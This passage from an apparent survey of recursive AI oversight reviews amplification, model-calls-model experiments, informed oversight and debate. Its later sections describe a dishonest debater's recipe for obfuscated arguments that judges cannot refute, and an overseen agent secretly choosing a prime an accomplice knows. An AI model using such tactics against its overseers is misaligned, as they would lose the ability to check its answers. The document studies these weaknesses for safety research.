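| Task | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Apply it half as many times, then do so again | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable defined as f(y, z) | Evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
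| Find the label that belongs to a group of linked points | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

A permutation rearranges a set of items. Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 4 and 4 back to 1. To find σ¹³(1), the result of applying σ to 1 thirteen times, H proceeds like this:

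- She asks X for σ⁶(1). It replies 7.
- She asks X for σ⁶(7). It replies 8.
- She looks up σ(8), which is 5, and gives this as her answer.

X then trains to answer 5 directly when asked for σ¹³(1). It learned σ⁶ earlier from two uses of σ³, and σ³ from three lookups. Two more doublings take it to the largest powers in the experiment, just below 64. H's lookups are always correct, but they cover only single applications of σ, and X gets no feedback on whether its answers about higher powers are right.

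The network task is less tidy, because H finds the first step from x to y by asking X that same question. She then gets another candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. (The paper's appendix names the wrong point here, apparently by mistake.) In unlimited HCH, this circularity could allow several behaviours. Here H's comparison pushes X towards shorter routes, though she also relies on X for the distances.

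X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas the loop needed at most 24,000 calls to H.

That saving depends on someone knowing how to split the problem, and for these tasks the splitting rule is most of the solution. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The results do show that the training loop can be stable when nobody supplies the final answers, which was not obvious for a model that learns from its own output.

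The paper argues that, for real tasks, H's way of splitting a question only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. But X has to retain most of that improvement, and H has to recognise an improvement without an answer key. The paper also points out that X may solve a problem completely differently from H, since training discards the subquestions. A person who approves of H's steps therefore can't assume that X follows them.

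### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, moved from algorithms to novels, using OpenAI's GPT-3. Reading and summarising a book took a person more than 13 hours, so they used a program to cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. For each task, the input also included as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit.

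People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. The researchers used this feedback to train a single model for all levels of the tree. A set of comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as H's turn in Ought's version of the tree. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, the model learned from a person's judgment of each summary, and its copies only supplied the material that the person read.

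To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the readers' own. Many read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir mentions that Laura has breast cancer without explaining who she is or why she matters.

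Some errors came from missing context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The people who judged the next level compared each summary only with the summaries it was made from, so they would have counted a false engagement as accurate if those summaries included it. A slow build-up of resentment can also be lost when each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary.

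More training at the upper levels didn't solve this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. They found that people agreed less about summaries when the material beneath them was less coherent, so errors low in the tree also made the human feedback less reliable.

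The study shows that people can usefully supervise parts of a job without seeing the whole. It provides less evidence about deliberation, because a program cut the text by length and nobody had to think of a good question. The researchers also never tested the last step of the loop, training a model to go straight from a book to its final summary, partly because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

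### Later training on combined answers

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that step with newer models in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. Their model answers the parts of a problem, and a fixed rule or the model itself combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers and moves on to longer problems. If ε is the probability that at least one part is answered wrongly, and ξ is the probability that the rule fails when every part is correct, a combined answer is wrong with probability at most ε + ξ. Combined answers are better training data than the model's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is below the error rate of the direct answers.

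The difference can be large. For chains of text-processing commands, 91% of the combined answers were correct in the first round, compared with 8% of the direct ones. But Shin and colleagues also found three ways for the loop to stall:

- The parts may be too unreliable. A model that could find its way through a single room 99.4% of the time averaged 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms after training. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.
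- The rule may be wrong. Adding 1160 and 2245 in two-digit blocks gives 33 and 105, which the rule joins into 33105 instead of 3405. Discarding sums that carry between blocks fixed the training data, and the model still learned to do such sums.
- The combined answers may never include what a harder problem needs. When the task was to find the longest run of one symbol, the rule picked the longer of two runs, so it could not produce a run longer than either. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the true run was three symbols longer.

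The same limit would apply to a tree trying to match Ramanujan if H only chose among her copies' suggestions.

Shin and colleagues also compared the trained model with its starting version, both with and without the question split up for it. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Starting model, whole question | Starting model, split question | Trained model, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
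| Mazes of 2–13 rooms | 0.0 | 88.6 | 80.9 |
| Sums of 8–23 digits | 0.0 | 23.2 | 93.7 |
| Chains of 2–6 commands | 5.2 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| Two-step questions about texts | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| Four-step questions about texts | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

In most rows, the trained model kept most of the gain from splitting and no longer needed anyone to split the question. On sums, it did far better than the starting model did with splitting, because the starting model still joined the blocks incorrectly whenever a digit carried. This is good evidence that distillation can work when the parts are reliable.

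The text questions are the closest to what H would face. To find the year the issuer of the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first names George III and then looks for the year of his death. The input to the last step includes the original question again. In the final round, the largest model's combined answers were correct 70.5% of the time, but more than half of those correct answers included a step that differed from the reference. Some of these steps may have differed only in using another name for the same thing. Even so, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model reached it through the steps.

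The dataset included the subquestions, and the other tasks also had known decompositions. Shin and colleagues leave open how a model could discover its own decompositions. Their experiments therefore test whether a model can learn a good way of dividing a problem, and they don't involve H's judgment about how to divide it.

*LADDER* (2025) gives the model more freedom by having it write easier versions of a hard problem and practise on them. Further practice during the test raised its accuracy on integration contest problems from 73% to 90%. But the model doesn't combine its answers to the easier versions into a solution to the hard problem. The method also depends on verifying answers, which is easy for an integral but hard for an investment plan.

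The name of the loop has been used more widely than its design. Deep Cogito states in *Cogito v1 preview* that it trains its language models by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, for the second version this meant training a model on its own chains of reasoning. That account mentions no H who divides the question, so the models' results are not evidence about HCH.

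### What repeated training does to a model's habits

Even if each round makes X more capable, many rounds might change how it behaves. The book-summary model came to favour summaries that began by saying a character "reflects". Wu and colleagues therefore restarted each round of reinforcement learning from a model trained on human examples, instead of continuing from the previous round's best model.

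*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a broader test of repeatedly training models on their own outputs. Traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) usually persisted or faded. They grew reliably only when researchers kept training the same model on preferences between answers, rather than restarting from the original model each round. This is mildly reassuring about Armstrong's fear that a small tendency to manipulate H would grow with each round, although these models were not trained on answers assembled from several copies. H's caution could also fade, which could be just as serious.

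## Language models that call copies of themselves

The models that Shin and colleagues trained no longer needed anyone to split the question, but other developers have a model split each new question. Their systems are structured like Christiano's HCHᴾ, in which a predictor P answers with the help of further calls to P. They also do far more work than Ought's volunteers could. A run may include thousands of calls, and one included more than three million.

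### Keeping the prompt outside the model

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it often starts to miss details well before the window is full. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gets around these limits by having a program store the prompt outside the model, as a variable in a Python session where the model can run code.

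Suppose the prompt lists 3,000 quiz questions, and the user wants to know how many of them ask for a number. A run of a Recursive Language Model (RLM) might go like this:

1. The program tells the main model, called the root, how long the prompt is and shows it the first few words.
2. The root writes code that prints a few lines, and finds that each line contains one question.
3. The root writes a loop that cuts the list into 60 batches of 50. For each batch, the loop calls a helper model and asks how many of the questions want a number.
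4. The code adds up the 60 replies and stores the total in a variable named "Final". The program returns that total to the user.

The root never reads most of the list. If its code prints something long, the program shows the root only the beginning. A variable name therefore works like a pointer in meta-execution, letting the root pass on text that it hasn't read. The root can also write a short loop that makes one call for every line of a prompt, or for every pair of lines, instead of writing out 60 separate requests. Zhang and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important part of the design.

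At depth 1, the helpers can't call other helpers. At depth 2, each helper has its own Python session and can call helpers of its own. Zhang and colleagues tested depths up to 3, so their trees had at most four levels, counting the root. When the root was GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the helpers were the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so those trees weren't made of copies of a single model.

### How much the recursion adds

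The four main tests differ in how much of the prompt the answer depends on. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a collection of program files. BrowseComp-Plus questions require combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents. Those documents contain 6 to 11 million tokens, or 22 to 40 times as many as GPT-5 could read at once. OOLONG has counting tasks like the quiz example, where nearly every line matters. The answers in OOLONG-Pairs are lists of pairs, so nearly every pair of lines matters, and 1,000 lines make 499,500 pairs.

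The table gives the results with GPT-5. The last column is an F1 score, which falls when the list leaves out correct pairs or includes wrong ones. The other columns are percentages of correct answers or similar scores.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising the prompt in stages | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
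| OpenCode, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tests, most of the gain came from moving the prompt out of the model. OpenCode, a coding agent, did about as well as the best RLM once it could open the prompt as a file. Recursion made the clearest difference on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose at every depth. That test has only 20 questions, but the increase is large.

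Deeper recursion didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66% on CodeQA without helpers and 44% at depth 3, although its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 46% to 68.7%. It often made syntax errors, and at greater depths its helpers also wrote code and made the same errors.

At depth 1 with GPT-5, the average cost per question ranged from $0.11 on CodeQA to $0.99 on BrowseComp-Plus. Having GPT-5-mini read all the BrowseComp-Plus documents once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. The RLM cost less because its code searched the documents and sent only some of them to helpers. A few runs were very expensive, though. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

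Researchers at Apple repeated three of the tests and doubt that recursion matters much (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*). GPT-5 did better without helpers on CodeQA (65.2% against 59.5%) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7% against 86.0%), while Qwen3-Coder did better with helpers on all three tests. Both CodeQA results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that depth-1 helpers raised GPT-5's score and lowered Qwen3-Coder's. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so chance could easily explain differences of this size.

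Alizadeh and colleagues also had the model write eight programs for each question. They kept the programs that gave the most common answer, then chose among these by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus to 94.6% without helpers. They conclude that recursion is not the main source of the RLM's gains. That seems right when code can find the relevant passages. But their main comparison leaves out OOLONG-Pairs, where recursion helped GPT-5 most, and GPT-5's best score on OOLONG still came from a version with helpers.

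A smaller study, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), found that recursion could make models slower and less accurate. It tested two other open models, with one run of 20 questions per condition, and depth 2 never beat depth 1. Alone, DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase in a long text every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. At depth 2 it succeeded 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6% alone to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek's rose from 0% alone to 42.1% at depth 1, but this is weak evidence that recursion helps, because Wang found that DeepSeek alone had reached answers but written them in the wrong format.

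A copy of H could easily make one of DeepSeek's mistakes. When asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. This is a sensible answer for someone who has the question but not the text.

### What a model gains from a fresh context

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyse a simpler design, which is Weak HCH with a model in H's place. The model has two operations, call and return. A call pauses the model's work and opens a new context in which a copy of the model sees only the subquestion. A return adds the copy's answer to the paused context and discards the rest of the new context. Any copy can make further calls.

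The main theorem concerns the longest text the model has to read at any moment. Paused contexts don't count, because a program can store them elsewhere. For a computation of T steps, the model needs room for the input plus an amount proportional to log T. Log₂ of a billion is about 30, so a billion steps require a small multiple of 30 tokens beyond the input. A model that keeps all its work in one growing sequence needs exponentially more room. The construction resembles Hubinger's for Weak HCH.

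Like Hubinger's proof, the theorem shows that calls reduce how much a model has to read, but not how much work has to be done. The input still has to fit in the context, so the theorem doesn't explain how an RLM handles 11 million tokens. If the depth of calls has a fixed limit, they let the model solve only what it could have solved by repeatedly summarising its work in a single context. Yang and colleagues also prove that adding specialised models, tools and a cleverer controller doesn't make it possible to solve anything that plain calls couldn't in principle solve with the same amount of context.

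In the first experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) learned to solve logic puzzles, which involve deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The model fixed one value and called a copy of itself on the simplified puzzle. If that failed, it tried the opposite value. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which were harder than any it had trained on. GPT-4o scored 69.9%, 55.2% and 48.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison favours the small model because it was trained in this kind of search, while GPT-4o and the other large models were only prompted.

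The second experiment is fairer. Three identical small networks learned from the same worked solutions to decide who wins positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board. One used calls, one wrote everything in a single sequence, and one wrote a single sequence but could erase finished work. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the network that used calls reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the network that could erase and 1.0% for the one that kept everything in a single sequence.

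### Why hiding the surroundings can help

A fresh context also changes what a model learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6 and adds 1 to get 7. When the model calls copies of itself, the copy working on square(double(2)) doesn't see that its caller will add 1 to the result.

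The comparison is tightly controlled. Two networks of the same design trained on the same worked solutions. One read the whole solution so far, and the other read only the current subproblem. With enough training, both were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind. The difference appeared when the worked solutions became longer than the training limit of 595 tokens:

| Length of the solution, compared with the limit | Reads only the subproblem | Reads everything |
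|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The network that read everything was soon doing little better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing one of ten digits.

Yang and colleagues suspected that this network had learned shortcuts. To check, they built training problems in which a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer, then tested both networks on problems where it didn't. The network that read everything was right 7.0% of the time and gave the inner number 92.7% of the time. The network with the narrow view was right 87.3% of the time. Across six tests of this kind, it scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, while the network that read everything scored between 0.3% and 14.7%.

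Their mathematical explanation assumes a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its training examples. A rule that uses a subproblem's surroundings may be shorter than any rule that uses only the subproblem. They prove that a rule this short must fail on at least one familiar subproblem when that subproblem appears by itself.

The six tests can't show that a narrow view prevents shortcuts in general, because the researchers placed every shortcut where only one network had access to it. Both networks could have learned a shortcut placed inside the subproblem. The mathematical guarantee covers familiar subproblems in new surroundings but not new subproblems. Accuracy dropped on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

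Arithmetic is also unusually well suited to this approach because the square of 4 is the same whatever it is needed for, while the right translation of *tu* in the French novel depends on its context.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used a separate model call for each move to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models working alone were reliable only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

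Every prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the new position, which a program puts into the next prompt. This makes the system a chain, like Ought's programming relay, except that notes don't accumulate. The position of twenty disks takes a few lines to write down at any point in the puzzle, so the last prompt is no longer than the first.

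The model, gpt-4.1-mini, made about one mistake in 1,000 moves, which would mean about 1,000 mistakes in a full run. The program therefore requested each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes. If errors were independent, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The program also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

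The run contained no errors. Meyerson and colleagues had checked beforehand whether mistakes repeated by testing 10,000 moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Voting alone might have failed on some of these.

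With at least three replies per move, the run took more than 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. According to their formulas, the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of moves, but exponentially with the number of moves made in each call. At one mistake per 1,000 moves, using calls that each made 10,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as using calls that each made one, because almost none of the longer calls would be entirely correct.

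### Who supplied the decomposition

A short ordinary program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the model the strategy to test whether it could carry out a plan, separately from whether it could think of one. Most of the other experiments also supplied the method. Programs wrote the searches that the logic and Go models learned from, as well as the arithmetic solutions. These results extend the suggestion from Hubinger's proofs that a tree can carry out a method somebody already has.

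The RLM is the main exception, since its root decides how to split the prompt. But Zhang and colleagues put worked examples of splitting in the root's instructions, and these greatly improved its performance on OOLONG, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. The root's first attempt at splitting also mattered, although it often recovered from a bad one.

Their clearest evidence comes from LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of parts that depend on one another. They tested GPT-5.2 alone, then as the root of an RLM, then with hints about how to divide the problems. The figures are percentages solved:

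| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | RLM | RLM with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM did much better than GPT-5.2 alone in chess and logic but much worse in computer science and mathematics. With hints, it did better in all five subjects. The ability to run code may explain part of the gain in chess and logic. The drop in mathematics without hints suggests that a model can fail to find a good decomposition that it could use if given one. This gap is the most important one for HCH, because H gets no hints from outside the tree.

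Models can learn some of this skill from examples. Zhang and colleagues had a large version of Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks as an RLM, three times each, and kept about 1,000 of the runs. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to imitate what the root did in those runs. Training took 48 hours on an advanced chip. Across the four main tests, the small model's scores as an RLM rose by a median of 28.3%, and it worked more than three times as fast. The small model learned to do what H′ does in Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's training loop, but it imitated a larger model instead of H.

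Meyerson and colleagues also tried having agents find the decomposition. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on which split to use. The researchers call the first results on multiplying large numbers promising. Multiplication is an easy case because schoolchildren learn how to break it into steps. Voting also requires the right answer at each step to be more likely than any particular wrong one, which may not be true when agents are choosing how to split a hard problem.

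### How close these systems come to HCH

The systems share the basic idea of HCH but differ in what each copy sees and what remains after she has answered:

| System | What a copy sees | What remains afterwards | Who decides how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | One question, written out | The answer | H |
| Meta-execution | A message, with the rest behind pointers | Every message and copy, unchanged | Copies of the agent |
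| RLM | For the root, excerpts and replies; for a helper, whatever the root sends | Variables, which later code can change | The root model |
| Call and return | The subquestion, sometimes with the original problem | The answer | The model, following its training examples |
| Tower of Hanoi | The strategy, the position and the last move | The new position | The researchers |

The RLM comes closest to meta-execution, because it can pass text to another copy without reading it. But its Python code can overwrite a variable, whereas nothing in meta-execution ever changes. The RLM also has no budget that each copy divides among the copies it calls. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. They leave runaway costs to future work.

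The largest difference is how much each copy reads. According to the root's instructions, an RLM helper can handle about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer could read about ten words. If one of the 1,000 documents contained a manipulative argument, a helper could read all of it and repeat it in its reply to the root. Christiano's hope that meta-execution would keep such arguments away from every copy is therefore no reason to trust an RLM.

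At the other extreme, a perfect run of the Tower of Hanoi system contains only 1,048,575 different situations, so someone could check the model's reply to each. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps make AI safer, because a call that sees only a small part of the task is easier to audit and has little opportunity to conspire with other calls. Their argument is reasonable for individual calls, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection about the whole system, because a call that moves disk 7 lacks the information to determine whether the finished plan would harm anyone.

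None of these systems is a predictor's HCH in Christiano's sense, because nobody trained their models to predict what a person would say after consulting those models. The developers trained models to match a program's solutions or another model's successful runs, or used existing models with new instructions. Language models learn from a lot of human writing, so the root may divide a task much as a person would. But the tree isn't modeled on any particular H, and nobody asked whether such a person would accept its answers. Wu and colleagues' book-summarizing system was closer to HCH in this respect, because people judged summaries at different levels.

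The results on ability are encouraging but limited. Trees and chains of model calls have handled prompts 40 times as long as one model can take and a task a million steps long, much more than the experiments with people achieved. They succeeded when the parts were easy and either the researchers or the model had a good way to divide the work. The deepest RLM had four levels, and the evidence that depth itself helps comes mostly from one test with 20 questions.

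These tests don't measure faithfulness, because each has an answer key. The number of quiz questions whose answer is a number is the same whatever the person asking cares about, so a tree that shared none of H's values could still get full marks. The $100,000 investment question has no answer key. Testing faithfulness on questions like it would need a person who answers them at length, a tree trained on her short answers, and a way for her to judge the tree's conclusions after more reflection than she had put into any one of its steps.

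Even when there is an answer key, a model can score well while reasoning badly. In the Go experiment, Yang and colleagues checked whether each network's search proved its answer. The network that wrote everything in one sequence named the right winner in 96.9% of positions but gave a valid proof in only 81.6%. The network that used calls named the right winner in 99.2% and gave a valid proof in 96.9%. The researchers could measure the difference between right answers and valid proofs because an exact solver had already solved every position on the board.

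## Checking an answer that nobody has seen whole

Nobody has an exact solver for the $100,000 investment question, so someone who asks a tree for a plan has to decide whether to trust it from the plan itself and perhaps the top copy's reasons. Reading these closely may not help. In the multiplication tree, one copy swapped two digits, so the copy at the top received a wrong number. She added correctly but reported a wrong product, and checking her addition would not have revealed the error.

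### What the checker has to know

Christiano calls this kind of difficulty the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it for a strong agent, B, that oversees a weaker agent, A. A proposes an action y, and B gives A a reward B(y), B's estimate of how good y is. If A can't predict where B's estimates go wrong, the best way for A to earn reward is to propose actions that really are good. But A may know something about y that B doesn't, even if B is smarter.

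This can happen with prime numbers. A can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, while a far more powerful B may be unable to recover the primes from the product. Suppose B asks for such a product to protect its data. A could choose a prime that an accomplice already knows, and B couldn't detect this from the product without knowing how A chose the primes.

If B rewards only actions whose good consequences it can foresee, the system becomes less capable, as it does when H refuses to act on advice she can't understand. B also can't reject every action that has consequences it doesn't understand, because every action has some consequences of that kind.

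A universal tree would have all of A's knowledge, but nobody has proved that a tree of people is universal. Debate instead gives a second system, with the same knowledge as A, a reason to tell the judge what is wrong with A's answer.

### One path through the tree

Suppose a debater claims that 351 × 5019 is 1,763,469 and lists the three products it added. Its opponent challenges the value given for 300 × 5019. The first debater defends that value by saying that 3 × 5019 is 15,075, which the opponent also challenges. The judge multiplies 3 by 5019, gets 15,057 and rules against the first debater without looking at the other two products.

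Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated distillation and amplification. Both split a large question into smaller ones, but a debate follows only one branch at each level. In cousin_it's tree of 1,111,111,111 people, a path from top to bottom passes through ten.

The debaters can't write out the whole tree for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may have a short computation it can follow, while the version a person could judge step by step is too long for the AI to produce. The debaters therefore use the short version to choose which part of the long one to write out.

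This works only if the opponent knows which branch to choose. If one person at the bottom of cousin_it's tree has made a mistake, an opponent who chooses at random will reach that person once in a billion debates.

Debate has done well in tests where the debaters could see evidence the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues had two programs compete to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In a later experiment with people, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, and the judges did significantly better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The judges also had a better sense of when they might be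 wrong. The experiment covered only one kind of task, which favoured debate because a debater who has read the story can usually find the passage that refutes a false claim.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes a harder test, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means that might work. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

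At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. Even very smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably choose the right answer. The researchers stopped comparing small differences in accuracy and set a demanding target of judges being right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

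They then gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and object to each other's claims. The next round is about one of those objections, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

This exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which step his opponent challenged.

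The remedy was to cross-examine a copy from an earlier round, because that copy doesn't know which step the questioner later challenged. People can't be copied, so the researchers relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the two went back to the earlier round, clarified the meaning and continued from there.

A different problem appeared when Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

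### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as a large argument with a few false steps, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are false. By the end of 2020, the team could build such arguments for every physics question it was studying, as far as it could tell.

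They also give a recipe. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which one. The debater can defend each of the two in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

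The judge then faces a problem of arithmetic. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, and the honest debater can say only that each is 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If exactly one of an argument's hundred steps is false and nobody knows which, each step is 99% likely to be true, but the chance that all are true is zero. If the steps are either all true or all false, and each is still 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 99%. A judge who is told only the probability of each step can't tell these cases apart. In the first case, checking ten steps at random would find the false one only a tenth of the time.

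*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses factoring as its example. In a version with a small number, a dishonest debater claims that 10,403 is prime, arguing that 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 101. (No larger number needs checking, because if 10,403 isn't prime, it has a prime factor below its square root, which is just under 102.) Of these 100 steps, only the last is false, since 10,403 = 101 × 103.

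The honest debater can prove the number isn't prime without knowing this. Dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁰⁴⁰² by 10,403 leaves 9,296. She knows from this proof that one of the 100 steps is false, but not which one.

The honest debater can try all 100 divisions for 10,403. Computers can quickly test whether a 617-digit number such as RSA-2048 is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that no factor lies in the lower part of the range and none in the upper part. The honest debater can't tell which claim is false, and if she picks one at random, her opponent splits that range again. She will almost certainly lose by ending at a small range that contains no factor.

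Barnes and Christiano don't expect this exact example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard, so failing to find one proves little. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out, and the two sides' estimates for a single step differed by at most about 4 percentage points. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide for the honest side.

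A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether her opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. She worried that an expert may distrust an argument only because its approach feels messy after long experience with physics problems. The expert can't easily turn this feeling into steps for a judge to check.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could quote the other's unsupported claims. Barnes thought this was close to how people would run debates in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write down, and debate was supposed to handle longer ones. The proofs that debate reaches PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust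 only answers to problems in MA, the class where a yes answer has a proof short enough to write out in full and a judge can check it quickly using random choices.

### Why HCH has the same problem

Ideal HCH with no size limit would do all the divisions, and one copy would find the factor. A tree of limited size, or a model trained to imitate the tree, has to rely on replies that nobody has worked out in full.

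Suppose H wants to know whether a large number is prime. She splits the possible factors into a hundred ranges and asks a trained model whether each range contains a factor. The model can't find factors of that size, but it has learned that most ranges contain none, so it answers "no factor here" every time and is right 98 or 99 times. H combines the replies correctly and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. If the next model is trained on her answer, it learns the mistake.

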